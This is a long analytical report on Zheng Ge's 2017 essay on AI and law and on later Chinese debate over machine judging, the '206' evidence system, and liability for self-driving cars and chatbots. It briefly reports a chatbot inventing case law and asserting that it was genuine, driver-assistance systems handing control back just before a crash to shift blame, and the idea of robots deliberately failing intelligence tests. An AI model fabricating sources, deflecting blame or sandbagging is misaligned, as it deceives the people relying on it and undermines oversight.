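# Zheng Ge's essay "Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Law" (人工智能与法律的未来, 2017)

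## The essay, its author and the China of 2017

"Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Law" (人工智能与法律的未来) is an essay by Zheng Ge (郑戈), a professor of public law at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. It appeared in 2017 in the Shanghai journal 探索与争鸣, known in English as *Exploration and Free Views*. It is about how artificial intelligence affects legal reasoning, the legal profession, liability for harm and regulation. Chinese legal scholars began to write about AI in large numbers that year, and many of them have since cited Zheng's essay.

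The essay is usually cited as issue 10 of 2017, pages 78 to 84. Neither its text nor its abstract was available for this report, so the page numbers come from citations, and anything credited to Zheng comes from works that quote or describe the essay. For the same reason, the report doesn't give the essay's thesis or the order of its argument.

### A constitutional lawyer turns to machines

Zheng came to AI late, from constitutional law and legal theory, the fields listed in a short biography from the Peking University School of Transnational Law. According to his Shanghai Jiaotong University faculty page, *Zheng Ge*, he took his first law degree at Sichuan University in 1991 and then worked for two years as a law enforcement officer in the province's Public Security Bureau. He earned a master's degree and a doctorate at Peking University, finishing in 1998, and another master's at Duke University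 in 2002. He taught at Peking University from 1998 to 2003 and at the University of Hong Kong from 2004 to 2014 before moving to Shanghai.

The faculty page also lists thirty-five publications, the latest from 2014, and none concerns AI. Zheng had written about Tibet and regional autonomy in the Chinese constitution, poverty law and the welfare state, crime victims in criminal procedure, and, repeatedly, the German sociologist Max Weber. The list therefore cannot show why he turned to AI in the next three years.

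Two of Zheng's older interests look like preparation for the essay. He wrote a book on Weber's account of law and modernity. Weber compared the judge suited to modern capitalism to an automaton that takes in the papers and the fee at the top and delivers the verdict at the bottom, with reasons read off from the code. Zheng also wrote twice on *The Common Law* (1881), which the American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes opened by declaring that the life of the law had been experience and not logic. Someone who knew both authors well would already have met the idea of the court as a machine, and a reason to doubt it, before engineers offered to build one. This is a guess from titles, though, and Zheng may have had other reasons.

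Zheng published the essay in *Exploration and Free Views*, which is not a law review, so he probably wanted readers outside law as well. According to Oriprobe's catalogue, the journal is organised by Shanghai's federation of social science associations and seeks debate between opposing views on important practical questions, within the limits of official political doctrine. When the journal turned thirty in 2015, Duan Gang (段刚, 2015) wrote in the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Bao* that it was influential among academics, but he criticised Chinese academic debate in general as either mutual politeness or plain abuse. The issue that carried Zheng's essay had at least one other article on AI, by He Yunfeng (何云峰), about the technology's effects on human labour, so its readers would have met AI as a social question that included law.

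### AlphaGo and the State Council's plan

Two events had brought AI to that public's attention. The first was the success of AlphaGo, a program built by Google's subsidiary DeepMind to play the board game Go. It beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016, and an improved version beat China's Ke Jie three to nothing in May 2017. *人工智能是否会威胁人类，现两极观点* ("Does AI threaten humanity? Opinion at two poles"), a 2017 survey of opinion in the Chinese science journal 科技导报, described technology companies around the world speeding up their AI plans after the first match. It also reported the investor Kai-Fu Lee's warning that the gravest threat was AI's effects on economic balance and on the distribution of power between countries.

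On 8 July 2017 four professors discussed artificial intelligence before some three hundred people in Shanghai, and 文汇报's *人工智能* (2017) printed the exchange ten days later. One slide by the computer scientist Wei Hui concerned driverless cars that cause accidents for which nobody can be convicted. Jiang Xiaoyuan, a historian of science at Zheng's university, pressed him on what he proposed to do about this. Wei replied that researchers' understanding of such harms was still shallow and that they would go on pushing the technology forward. He then gave an example that supported Jiang's concern. A designer might let cars read the state of each traffic light from a website instead of through a camera, which sounds perfect in theory, but the cars would crash if someone hacked the site. Later Wei raised the idea of legislation for AI modelled on the laws on cloning, with machine consciousness as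 the line not to cross. The other two panelists were a neuroscientist and a sociologist, so the panel discussed liability and legislation without a lawyer.

The second event followed within days of the printed discussion. On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, made public its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The English translation, Foundation for Law and International Affairs' *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2023), presents AI as "the new focus of international competition" and as a strategic technology. Much of the plan's interest for lawyers lies in three provisions that Tencent Research Institute's *Ten Trends in Artificial Intelligence Law* (2021) picks out:

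- The State Council wanted more research on the legal, ethical and social problems of AI, and it wanted laws, regulations and ethical norms to govern it.
- It backed "smart courts" (智慧法院), the programme to digitise China's courts and bring AI into their work. AI was to help with collecting evidence, analysing cases and reading legal documents.
- It proposed "AI + X" training, in which students combine AI with another discipline, and it named law among the disciplines.

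In Shanghai the second of these was already under way. Cui Yadong, then president of the Shanghai High People's Court, wrote *“Artificial Intelligence” Makes Judicature More Just, Efficient and Authoritative* (2017) in the same month that Zheng's essay appeared. Cui called AI the most popular technology term of 2017 and said the city's courts were actively working it into their trials. Using AI to help judge cases was therefore the announced policy of the high court in the city where Zheng taught law.

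Criminal law publications on AI grew very rapidly from 2017, and Liu Yanhong (刘艳红, 2019), in *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判* ("A critique of anti-intellectualism in AI legal research"), suggests that the policy signal from the plan may have been the reason. This is plausible for the growth as a whole, but it is a weaker explanation for Zheng's essay. The essay came out within about three months of the plan, which is a short time to conceive, write and place an academic article, and AlphaGo had given him reason to start earlier.

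### Rules, examples and two kinds of question

The debate that Zheng joined depends on a technical difference, which a severance calculation can illustrate. Under Article 47 of China's Labour Contract Law, an employer who ends a worker's contract generally owes one month's pay for each full year of service. A remaining period of six months or more counts as a full year, and a shorter one earns half a month's pay. A programmer can write this as a few "if, then" instructions. The result is a rule-based system, a program that applies rules written by people. For a worker with three years and seven months of service and a wage of 8,000 yuan a month, the program calculates four months' pay, or 32,000 yuan, and it can display the rule behind each step.

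Article 39 of the same law is harder to program. It lets an employer dismiss a worker without compensation for a *serious* breach of the employer's rules, and nobody can write a complete list of serious breaches. A developer may therefore turn to machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from examples. The developer collects thousands of past judgments, each with its facts and outcome, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the courts' as closely as possible. Given a night watchman who fell asleep twice on duty, it might then return a 70 per cent chance that a court would find the breach serious, even though no one has written a rule about sleeping watchmen. The figure may reflect the facts that a judge would care about or the habits of one district's courts, and the developer may not be able to tell which.

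The two programs also respond differently when the law changes. If the legislature changes the formula in Article 47, a programmer can correct the rule-based system in an afternoon. The learning system keeps reproducing the old law until it has new judgments to learn from, or until someone notices and corrects the error.

At the Shanghai discussion, Wei Hui recalled that computer scientists had favoured rule-based AI, built on logic, from the 1950s into the 1990s, and had then found that it could not solve many complex problems. By 2017 Chinese developers of legal software were training it on decisions in China Judgments Online, the Supreme People's Court's public database. The article *法律与人工智能的法哲学思考* (2018) ("Reflections on law and AI from legal philosophy"), which draws on repeated visits to Chinese legal-AI start-ups, puts their products at the level of a first- or second-year law student.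 The products were particularly weak at finding facts. In standardised fields such as traffic accidents and labour disputes, the user picked the facts from a menu and the program reasoned from them. In the watchman's case, the software would therefore have accepted one party's claim that he was asleep, with no exchange of evidence and no questioning in court.

In *法律人工智能新范式* ("A new paradigm for legal AI"), Yu Chengfeng (余成峰, 2024) connects rule-based systems with the idea that law is closed, in that it decides cases by its own norms, and data-based systems with the idea that law is open to what happens in the world. Yu's earlier article, *法律的“死亡”* ("The 'death' of law"), explains that law keeps people's expectations stable by *refusing* to learn. A lender whose borrower defaults keeps the right to repayment however common default becomes, whereas a system that learned from the world would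 come to expect less repayment. If learning machines took over law's work, Yu argues, law would lose the function that sets it apart. This may be overstated, since courts and legislatures do change the law when practice changes, though slowly, but a forecast of what judges will do still differs from a statement of what they ought to do.

Chinese scholars draw a second distinction, which Ma Changshan (马长山) records in a footnote to *司法人工智能的重塑效应及其限度* ("How judicial AI reshapes the courts, and its limits"). Legal AI (法律人工智能) is software that does or assists legal work such as research, drafting, predicting outcomes or judging. The law of AI is the set of rules on how people build and use AI and who is responsible for the harm it does. In the watchman's case, a question about legal AI is whether a labour court should look at the program's 70 per cent at all. A question for the law of AI is whether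 the developer must pay if a faulty program makes the watchman lose his claim.

The terms "weak AI" and "strong AI" also appear throughout the Chinese debate. Weak AI does particular tasks, as the programs above do. Strong AI would have general, human-like intelligence, and nobody had built it by 2017. Within a few minutes, the Shanghai professors went from discussing weak AI to discussing strong AI, from hacked traffic lights to robots that might deliberately fail an intelligence test to avoid alarming people. A law written for the problems of weak AI may be of little use for those of strong AI.

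### The essay's range, and a lecture on the same theme

Two of Zheng's four subjects, legal reasoning and the legal profession, concern legal AI, while liability and regulation concern the law of AI. The essay is seven journal pages long, with less than two pages for each subject, so it can hardly treat any of them fully. Its breadth suits a journal of general debate better than a law review.

Such breadth can be defended, because a court that relies on faulty software faces both kinds of question in a single case, and a scholar who studies only one will miss half of the problem. But the two require different knowledge. Judging whether a program can reason about law takes legal theory and some computer science, while deciding who pays for a crash takes tort law, which covers compensation for wrongful harm. Zheng's publications up to 2014 suggest that he was much better prepared for the first.

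Zheng also gave a lecture at Southeast University in Nanjing under a similar title, "Artificial Intelligence and Future Rule of Law". The university's law school gave the date as 20 October, without a year. It reported that Zheng covered the background to law's encounter with AI, the history of the technology, and its effects on daily life and social science research. He then compared AI with blockchain, a shared record kept on many computers so that no single party can secretly alter it, and closed with national security and international competition.

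The lecture covered blockchain and national security, which are not among the four subjects of the 2017 essay, and the report of the lecture mentions neither judges nor liability. That report is a few sentences of campus news, as much about Zheng's humour as his argument, and he may well have discussed judges at length without it being recorded. It is too brief to show that Zheng the lecturer cared less about the courtroom than about the contest between states, which was also the State Council's theme. Nor is the lecture evidence of what the essay argued, so blockchain and national security can be attributed only to the lecture until a work quoting the essay shows that they appear there too.

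## Can a machine reason and judge like a lawyer?

Zheng's essay dealt with legal reasoning and the legal profession, and by the end of 2019 several other Chinese scholars, including Ji Weidong of Zheng's own law school, had published detailed arguments about both. Their work shows what Chinese lawyers of the time thought a machine could not do, and why, but it isn't evidence of Zheng's own view. Most of their reasons concern particular steps in reaching a judgment, so it helps to follow one case through them.

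### An unpaid loan

Suppose Chen sends Wang 50,000 yuan by phone in the autumn of 2025. Wang replies, "You'll have it back by New Year, and I'll make it worth your while." Chen sues for the money in the spring. Wang tells the court that he repaid it in cash at a Spring Festival dinner, and a cousin says she saw him do it.

The court has to find the facts first. The transfer and the message are already digital, so software can retrieve them, put them in order and point out that Wang's bank records show no withdrawal before the dinner. In *人工智能与事实认定* ("Artificial intelligence and fact-finding"), Li Zheng (栗峥) divides such work into three stages: turning evidence into data, combining the data by calculation, and giving a conclusion people can understand. In the second stage, Li writes, the machine relies mainly on probability, not causes. It might calculate that borrowers who claim to have repaid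 in cash but have no receipt usually lose. But the court needs to know what happened at this dinner, which left no data, so it has to decide whether the cousin is telling the truth.

Choosing the rule is easier. Chinese courts require a borrower who claims to have repaid a loan to prove it, and a program can find that rule and apply it. The choice becomes difficult when valid rules conflict. If Chen had known that Wang wanted the money for illegal gambling, the duty to repay a loan would conflict with the rule that voids loans made for unlawful ends. In *人工智能时代的法律议论* ("Legal argument in the age of AI"), Ji Weidong (季卫东, 2019) accepts that a computer can reason from a rule and a set of facts to a result, and can match a case with similar ones. But Ji argues that it cannot decide which of several valid norms comes first or make value judgments.

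Some of the interpretation is easy. Article 680 of the Civil Code treats an unclear promise of interest between two individuals as no promise, so "worth your while" earns Chen nothing, and software that has the Code can establish that. "New Year" is harder because it could mean 1 January 2026 or the Spring Festival on 17 February, depending on how these two people talk to each other. Once the court has chosen a date, applying the rule is arithmetic. At 3 per cent a year, late interest for the 47 days between the two dates is about 193 yuan, which Wang would owe on the earlier reading even if the cousin is right about the dinner.

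Last, the judge gives reasons. Software can draft them, but a draft based on similar cases may read well without explaining why the court disbelieved the cousin. Ji borrows an account of legal argument from the Japanese philosopher Tatsuo Inoue, in which each side addresses the people who disagree with it, and anyone who objects must say why. On this account, the judge's reasons are an answer to Wang, so a document that would suit any similar defendant is not enough.

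### Are the limits permanent?

Ji's main worry is that relying on software will reduce argument in court. Courts adopt it to remove the judge's personal preferences, but the program fixes in advance which questions matter, so the parties have less to argue about and the judge has less to decide. Nobody can see how the program works, so a decision that was supposed to be perfectly objective may be as arbitrary as a despot's. Ji therefore wants designers of smart courts to leave room for face-to-face argument, and would limit AI for now to single, fairly elementary tasks.

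He also has a constructive proposal, which is to organise the law's values before a machine handles them. It starts from 64 commonplaces of legal argument that the German scholar Gerhard Struck collected, such as "later law repeals earlier law" and "reliance deserves protection". Ji compares them with the eight tests of good law in Lon Fuller's *The Morality of Law*, which he cites in Zheng's own Chinese translation. To give the commonplaces weights, he turns to network analysis:

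- Draw a line between any two commonplaces that bear on each other, and record the lines in a table *R*, with 1 for a line and 0 for none.
- Score each commonplace by its number of lines. These scores form a column *P*.
- Replace each score with the sum of its neighbours' scores, which is the product *R × P*, and repeat until the proportions settle.

A commonplace then scores higher if its neighbours are well connected. In Ji's example with six commonplaces, the scores start at 1, 1, 4, 3, 3 and 2, and after one round they are 4, 4, 8, 9, 9 and 6. His final table puts the third commonplace at 0.89, behind the fourth and fifth at 1.00. This seems to be a mistake, since continuing the calculation gives all three the same score. A more serious problem is that connections within the law as a whole don't determine what matters in a particular dispute. "Reliance deserves protection" may be central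 to contract law and still be irrelevant to Chen, who might not have relied on anything Wang said.

Wu Xuyang (吴旭阳), who had visited the legal-AI start-ups, was more optimistic about the long run. Wu thought the defects of legal AI came mainly from immature technology rather than from anything in law, so later systems might well approach or equal human lawyers. If a database recorded nearly all human behaviour, he thought, legal AI might even overtake them. Such a database would resolve the case of the cash at the dinner, but only because the dinner would be recorded, and many people would rather accept an occasional wrong judgment about a loan than live under that surveillance.

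Ma Changshan (马长山) argued that AI can promote formal justice, the equal treatment of like cases under the same rules, but can hardly achieve substantive justice, a fair result for the people concerned, when a case is complex. Suppose Wang admits the debt but has lost his job and is paying for a child's operation. A program that treats him like every other defaulting borrower is consistent, while a judge might press both sides to settle on instalments. This is a good reason to keep a judge in such cases, but it is less convincing as a claim about what software can do. A program could be given the facts about the operation too, and Ma still has to explain why its response to them should not count.

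### What the "206" system checked

Shanghai's "206" system is a useful test because it dealt with fact-finding, the step where these scholars thought machines were weakest. It is named after 6 February 2017, the day two senior Party officials told the city's high court to build it. The court worked with the police, the prosecutors and the technology company iFlytek, and started trial runs on 3 May. Cui, the court's president, said the aim was to prevent wrongful convictions by making every agency collect and check evidence to the same standard.

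The builders first listed what a criminal file should contain at each stage, from the opening of the case through arrest and indictment to trial. By October 2017 they had done this for seven offences, including homicide, theft and telephone fraud, and had set 1,039 standards in all. The software reads scanned documents, extracts the relevant details and compares them with the standards and with each other. It then alerts the official to gaps, defects and contradictions. It could also suggest similar cases and sentences, and assess whether a suspect was a danger to society.

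Cui called deep learning, a form of machine learning, the core engine of the system, but people had written the standards for sufficient evidence. Learning from examples helped the program read the file, which then had to pass a test much closer to a rule-based system. This design was probably sensible, because an official can look up a written standard and dispute it.

Twenty-five police stations, prosecutors' offices and courts took part in the trial. By the end of October they had entered 65 cases with 20,192 pieces of evidence, and the system had found 48 flaws, or about one in every 420 pieces. Cui presented this as early success. But we can't tell how well the system worked without a count of the flaws it missed and its false alarms. Wrongful convictions are rare, so 65 cases are also very few for testing a system meant to prevent them.

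Cui also claimed that outside influence cannot corrupt AI, because it has no material desires or emotional ties, and that the system overcame the subjectivity of individual officials. Nobody can bribe a program, but this one examines files that the police compile. If an officer leaves out a witness who supports the suspect's alibi, the program may have no contradiction to detect.

Zuo Weimin (左卫民, 2019), in *热与冷* ("Hot and cold"), cites a similar criticism by the scholar Liu Pinxin, who found that the system mainly reviewed the form of evidence and had trouble reviewing its substance. For example, a program can easily notice that an interrogation record lacks a signature, but it can't easily tell whether the confession in it is true. A missing signature may still matter a great deal, because rules of form exist partly to expose coercion, so checking form is useful, though it is a much smaller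 achievement than judging evidence.

"206" also raises procedural concerns. Zheng Xiaotong (鄭曉彤, 2019), in a master's thesis at National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan, examined the system under the headings of due process, transparency, accountability and equality. The shared design seems riskiest for due process. Chinese criminal procedure expects police, prosecutors and courts to restrain one another, and Cui argued that common standards would help them do so. They might, but if a standard is wrong, all three agencies will make the same mistake. An article on legal AI in prosecutors' work, *法律人工智能*, concluded that such aids cannot cure the system's problems unless the officials improve too.

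### Strong support, weak use

Outside the "206" trial, Shanghai's judges already had 35 digital subsystems. Cui called these indispensable to the judges, citing up to 18,000 visits a day, but visits are a poor measure of usefulness. Zuo asked judges in one city about the tool their court gave them for finding similar cases, and some said the cases it found were not really similar. Its cases came from a few provinces, such as Henan and Shandong, and clustered in certain years. Many judges used commercial search services instead, and some in Jiangsu said they had never used their province's much-publicised system.

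These reports come from some judges in a few places, not from a survey, but Zuo's explanation for them is persuasive. China's government supported legal AI more strongly than almost any other government, while developers mostly used general-purpose technology and knew little about what judges needed. The data were also worse than their volume suggested. China Judgments Online held nearly thirty million documents by June 2017, as Wu noted, but it lacked many cases against officials and many suits against the government. Published judgments also leave out the judges' deliberations, which often contain the real grounds for the decision. A program trained on these judgments learns how courts justify their decisions in public, which may differ from how they reached them.

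We can learn little from the tools that disappointed judges in 2018 about what a machine could do with better data and technology. The evidence favoured Wu on this point, but only once a new kind of program appeared.

### From examinations to judgments

Within a few years, large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text and can write on almost any subject, had made Wu's comparison of legal AI products with junior law students out of date. The Paper's *用人工智能判决案件* ("Deciding cases with AI", 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 passed the uniform American bar examination in early 2023. In August 2024 the developers of a Chinese legal model named 法观 announced that it had passed China's national examination, with 182 marks on the multiple-choice part, two above the usual pass mark.

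A court in Cartagena, Colombia, had gone further in January 2023. The mother of a boy with autism wanted his health insurer to waive fees for his treatment and pay for his transport. The judge ruled for the boy, and his judgment quoted the questions he had asked ChatGPT and its answers. He said he used the program to add reasons and save drafting time, and that it in no way replaced his decision. The Paper's commentator thinks it did add reasons and save time, but admits that its answers largely matched the judge's own reasons, and infers the time saved partly from the judge's choice to use it. A Colombian law professor called the practice irresponsible because the judge didn't understand how the tool worked or its risks.

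The critics' best example came four months later, when a New York lawyer filed a ten-page brief citing six precedents that ChatGPT had invented. When he asked the program about them, it answered that they were genuine. Today's models are far better than the one he used, but the case points to a weakness that Chinese scholars had not stressed, which is that a machine can produce plausible reasoning from sources that do not exist. They had expected machines to reason too mechanically from their sources.

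In December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on AI in the courts. It called for a fairly complete system of judicial AI by 2025, but barred AI from deciding cases in a judge's place, however advanced the technology becomes. Judges may use AI output only for reference and remain responsible for the decision, and anyone offered AI help may refuse it or stop using it at any time. In *人工智能嵌入法治* ("Embedding AI in the rule of law"), Zheng Yushuang (郑玉双, 2024) defends much the same division of labour and sees collaboration between people and machines as the best prospect for smart justice.

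Within those terms, AI now does more to review evidence. Writing in China's *Procuratorial Daily*, Fei Eli (费鄂利) and Wu Xi (吴喜, 2025) describe prosecutors using generative AI for a first review of chat logs and payment records. The software summarises the main points and flags possible contradictions and gaps in the review. This goes well beyond looking for missing signatures, although Fei and Wu also warn of opaque algorithms, biased data and unclear responsibility. In *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, Avery (2026) writes that judges and legislators abroad now acknowledge using AI to draft opinions and shape statutes.

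### The lawyer's work

Lawyers in private practice face no rule like the Supreme People's Court's, so software can take over as much of their work as clients will accept. Zuo describes an early contest in which a program from the company LawGeex and twenty experienced lawyers reviewed five confidentiality agreements. The program was 95 per cent accurate and took 26 seconds, while the lawyers averaged 85 per cent and took 92 minutes. Confidentiality agreements are an easy case because, as Zuo notes, they are numerous and most follow a template. The market has since broadened. In *AI in the law*, an openly optimistic article in the *Michigan Bar Journal*, Hoque lists established firms such as Westlaw alongside start-ups such as Harvey and Legora, and expects the tools to save time and cut costs.

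Chen's lawyer could now give most of the paperwork to such a tool. The lawyer would still need to advise Chen on whether to sue, question the cousin, and perhaps persuade Wang to settle. It is doubtful whether that is enough work for as many lawyers as before, particularly the young ones, who have traditionally learned the trade by doing the paperwork.

### Incapacity and permission

Language models have clearly passed some of the limits that Chinese scholars described in 2018 and 2019. Ji wrote that dialogue systems reasoned badly because they lacked common sense and could not grasp what words mean. A language model can now set out both readings of "New Year" and use the rest of the conversation to pick the more likely one, though philosophers may still dispute whether it understands the phrase. It can also rank competing norms and defend the ranking, so the claim that computers cannot do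 this no longer fits their output.

The argument about fact-finding has held up better because it depends little on the quality of the software. A better model can extract more from the records, but the cash at the dinner left no record, and a human judge has the same problem. The judge's advantage is that the court can summon the cousin, question her and take responsibility for believing her or not.

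In 2017 one could say that machines should not judge because they judged badly. The Supreme People's Court's rule against machines deciding cases applies even if they come to judge well, so it needs a different justification. Avery's "hard problem" is whether law made by a machine can have the legitimacy of law made by people. The "easy" problems, such as accuracy and transparency, have solutions that people can at least imagine. Ji's account of argument offers part of an answer to the hard problem, because it treats a judgment as something a court owes to the losing party in particular. It also suggests checking whether judges read the drafts they sign. A judge who signs a machine's draft unread has complied with the 2022 opinion on paper, but Wang can still fairly ask who considered his cousin's evidence.

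## Who answers when a machine causes harm?

A judge who relies on faulty software still signs the judgment and remains responsible for it. When a self-driving car hits someone, there may be no person who approved the car's decision and is responsible for it. Zheng's answer isn't known, so the proposals below come from other scholars. There is no evidence that his essay influenced them or the Chinese authorities' rules.

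### A pedestrian with an umbrella

Suppose Li crosses a street in the rain on a green light, half hidden by a large umbrella. Zhao's car is steering and braking by itself. Its software learned to recognise pedestrians from millions of images, but hardly any showed an umbrella from this angle. The software classifies Li as a roadside stall, so the car doesn't brake, and the impact breaks Li's hip. The medical bills come to 98,000 yuan, and lost income and lasting disability cost another 200,000.

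Zhao's compulsory insurance pays first. Under limits in force since 2020, it covers up to 18,000 yuan of medical costs and up to 180,000 for death or disability, including lost income. Li therefore receives 198,000 yuan and is still 100,000 short. Li could receive less, because the limits fall to a tenth when the insured side is not responsible for the accident, and an insurer may argue that Zhao wasn't driving.

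Under fault liability, Li has to prove that somebody was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury. If the car only assists its driver, Zhao had to keep watching the road, and Li can recover the 100,000 yuan by showing that Zhao was reading messages. But if the maker sold the car as able to drive itself on this street, Zhao may have done nothing wrong by looking away. Li would then have to prove that the maker was careless. Even if its engineers saw the software miss umbrellas in tests and its managers released it anyway, an injured pedestrian has little chance of discovering that.

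China's traffic law already spares Li much of this trouble. When a vehicle hits a pedestrian who was not at fault, Article 76 of the Road Traffic Safety Law makes the vehicle's side pay whatever the compulsory insurance doesn't cover. If Li had crossed on red, the court could reduce the sum, and a vehicle's side entirely free of fault would owe at most 10 per cent. But the law was written for drivers, and it doesn't make clear who counts as the vehicle's side when nobody drives. Zhao might be only a passenger in a car that belongs to someone else and runs on a company's software, so it could be Zhao, the owner or the company. Shen Jianbo (沈建波, 2024), in *中国における自動運転車による交通事故責任についての考察（1）* ("Liability for traffic accidents caused by self-driving cars in China"), treats the liability of a car's user separately from that of its owner or keeper.

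Product liability lets Li sue the maker or the seller without proving carelessness, but Li must still prove that the car was defective and that the defect caused the injury. A defect is, roughly, an unreasonable danger to people or property, which is easier to recognise in a snapped brake cable than in software that detects almost every pedestrian. If the car misses fewer people in the rain than human drivers do, the maker will argue that the injury came from the small risk that remains in a reasonably safe product. Li will answer that a competitor's car would have stopped. The result may depend on which comparison the court accepts. Chinese law also excuses a maker if the science of the time could not have revealed the defect when the car went on sale, and makers may be tempted to use this defence when no engineer can list everything the software has learned.

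Zhao may therefore have been careful and the car free of defects. Somebody must still bear the 100,000 yuan, and traffic law may assign it to Zhao's side even though Zhao could not have prevented the accident.

### Could the car pay?

The American lawyer John Frank Weaver proposed legal personhood for this case. *人工智能机器人的法律责任* (2019) ("The legal liability of AI robots"), a Chinese translation of part of his book, separates AI that mainly offers people convenience from AI that mainly improves their performance, and would require humans to supervise only the second kind. A car that takes its owner home looks like a convenience, while a surgical robot helps a surgeon operate better. If the supervisor was not at fault, no other person caused the accident and the product had no defect, Weaver would hold the AI itself liable and pay victims from insurance or a reserve. He argues that this reflects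 the real cause of the accident, encourages makers to innovate and compensates victims fully and promptly.

Li would then sue the car. What Li would have to prove depends on the standard of conduct the law sets for cars. If Li must show that the car drove worse than a reasonable driver, the argument about comparisons starts again. If Li only has to show that the car caused the injury, Li wins easily, but the scheme then amounts to no-fault insurance.

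Chinese scholars have debated a similar plan. Makers, developers and drivers would pay into a fund for each smart car, and the law would give the car an "instrumental personality", a limited legal status that serves a practical purpose. Feng Jue (冯珏), in *自動走行車による事故の責任分担時の財産基礎* ("The assets behind liability for self-driving car accidents"), attributes the idea of the fund to Xu Zhongyuan and opposes the legal personality by asking what property would cover the liability. Feng had already argued that those who want to give robots a fictional personality must show that it is needed.

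Funding is the weakest part of the idea of making the car a legal person. A car earns nothing, so all the money in its reserve comes from people or companies. Zhao's insurer has already paid Li 198,000 yuan without anyone declaring the car a person, and with higher limits it could pay the rest. Personhood makes a difference only if it replaces Li's claim against somebody else. In that case, Li bears the rest of the loss once the reserve runs out, and the maker has less reason to fix the software.

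Supporters can point out that companies are legal persons too, but a company acts through people, who may lose money or their jobs when it has to pay and will probably be more careful next time. Weaver has a good point about prompt payment, but a reserve could provide that without the car owning it.

### The Supreme People's Court's answer

On 7 September 2026 China's highest court issued its *Opinion on Lawfully Hearing Disputes Involving Artificial Intelligence* (关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见), in 24 articles. China still had no AI statute, so the court worked from the Civil Code and other existing laws. It divides responsibility among developers, providers and users, and leaves the machine itself out. Article 3 makes fault liability the default wherever no statute sets a stricter rule. To decide whether someone was at fault, and how badly, judges are to consider:

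- the setting in which people used the AI, how autonomous and transparent it was, and how far its risks reached;
- what developers and providers did to prevent harm, and what was technically possible;
- how well the user could foresee and control the harm.

This default matters less for Li than it first appears, because the court kept the existing rules for cars in traffic law and product liability. Sun Haoliang (孙昊亮, 2026), in *规则转译* ("Translating rules"), explains that the court put AI with a physical body, such as a self-driving car, under product liability because it acts directly on people and property. To judge whether such a product is defective, courts should consider its nature and purpose, its capacity to learn by itself and the user's degree of control. These factors seem to favour Li if Zhao had no practical way to intervene, since safety then depended entirely on the car. They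 don't settle whether the umbrella error was a defect.

The court was more specific about cars that only assist their drivers. If a defect and the driver's fault together cause the same harm, the victim can claim from the driver and from the maker or seller in one case. The legal scholar Shen Weixing, interviewed in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster, describes this as sharing responsibility between human and machine. Shen says that under Article 1172 of the Civil Code, each side pays according to its responsibility, or equally if a court can't separate their shares. So if Zhao was reading messages and the court puts 60 per cent of the responsibility on the defect, the maker owes 60,000 yuan of Li's remaining loss and Zhao owes 40,000. But if Zhao has no money, Li can't make the maker cover Zhao's part.

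The press focused on assisted-driving systems that switch themselves off, perhaps deliberately, about a second before a collision and return control to the driver. At 60 kilometres an hour a car covers nearly 17 metres in a second, so few drivers could take over in time. Liu Xi (刘曦, 2026), in *“临危甩锅”成历史* ("Passing the blame at the last moment is history"), suggests that the court may have ended this practice. The headline overstates the change. A maker can no longer rely on the handover alone, but Li still has to show a defect. The driver's duty also remains, since in February 2026 the same court had published a criminal case in which it treated a man who switched on driver assistance as still the driver.

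Evidence may matter more to Li than any of these rules. Courts can now order makers, sellers and operators to hand over true and complete records of what the car did, as far as the case requires. Cheng Zijiao (程子姣, 2026) explains in *小螺号｜最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* that if a company refuses without good reason, the court may accept the other side's account of what the records would have shown. The industry researcher Ji Xuehong, whom Liu Xi quotes, had earlier wanted the better-informed party to carry more of the burden of proof. The Supreme People's Court did something similar for copyright disputes. Liu Yan (刘言, 2026) reports in *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* ("The Supreme People's Court issues its first rules for judging AI cases") that a developer that denies infringement has to produce evidence about its training data, its training process and how the model runs. Similar evidence about umbrellas in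 the training images would help Li a good deal.

A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, submitted to the National People's Congress Standing Committee on 25 August 2026, would go further by punishing the maker or importer for traffic violations that occur while a car's self-driving function is on. Penalties are separate from compensation, so this provision alone wouldn't pay Li's bills. But if the car had run a red light, the authorities would pursue the company instead of Zhao, a large change from treating the person in the driving seat as the driver.

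### A chatbot's false statement

Suppose an employer asks a chatbot about Li, the chatbot falsely replies that Li was convicted of staging accidents for insurance money, and Li loses a job offer. Under Article 7 of the opinion, Li should notify the provider, with initial evidence and proof of identity. The provider is liable if it fails to take the necessary measures in time, such as stopping the chatbot from producing the claim. If a user had deliberately prompted the chatbot to invent the conviction, that user would be liable, and so would a provider that ignored the notice.

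Chinese law already had a notice rule for platforms that host other people's posts. Sun describes how the court adapted it to AI. Li's notice doesn't need a web address, because the lie isn't on any page until the model generates it. Zhou Jiahai, a court official quoted by Cheng, defends the rule by arguing that a provider can't foresee every prompt or check every answer before a user sees it. That is true, and a duty to guarantee every sentence would probably force most chatbots to shut down. But Li may never learn why the employer withdrew the offer, and can't send a notice about a private conversation. Even after a notice, a filter that catches one wording of the lie may miss another.

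The opinion also fits awkwardly with the rules that regulators apply. Article 9 of China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI makes providers responsible as *producers* of online content, but in Li's claim for damages the provider is treated more like a host, although its own system generated the false statement. *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026) ("Technology is no exemption card"), in the newspaper *People's Court Daily*, reports that the court's drafters thought harm from generative AI closely resembled older online infringements. It also mentions two judgments from before the opinion. In China's first case over an AI "hallucination", a false statement that a model presents as fact, the court found the provider not liable. Another court held a provider liable after its AI had invented a criminal charge. So providers could already lose such cases, and the opinion mainly sets out what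 both sides should do before they reach court.

The line between words and physical products is harder to defend. Sun argues that generative AI should stay under fault liability because it produces digital information and doesn't directly injure anyone. In high-risk fields such as medicine and finance, providers owe more care, but the claimant must still prove fault. Yet if a chatbot tells Li to take ten times the right dose of a painkiller, the injury may be worse than a broken hip. One can reply that Li could have checked the dose on the packet, whereas a pedestrian can't check what an approaching car will do. That reply becomes weaker as people come to rely on these systems, and it hardly applies once a language model gives instructions to a machine.

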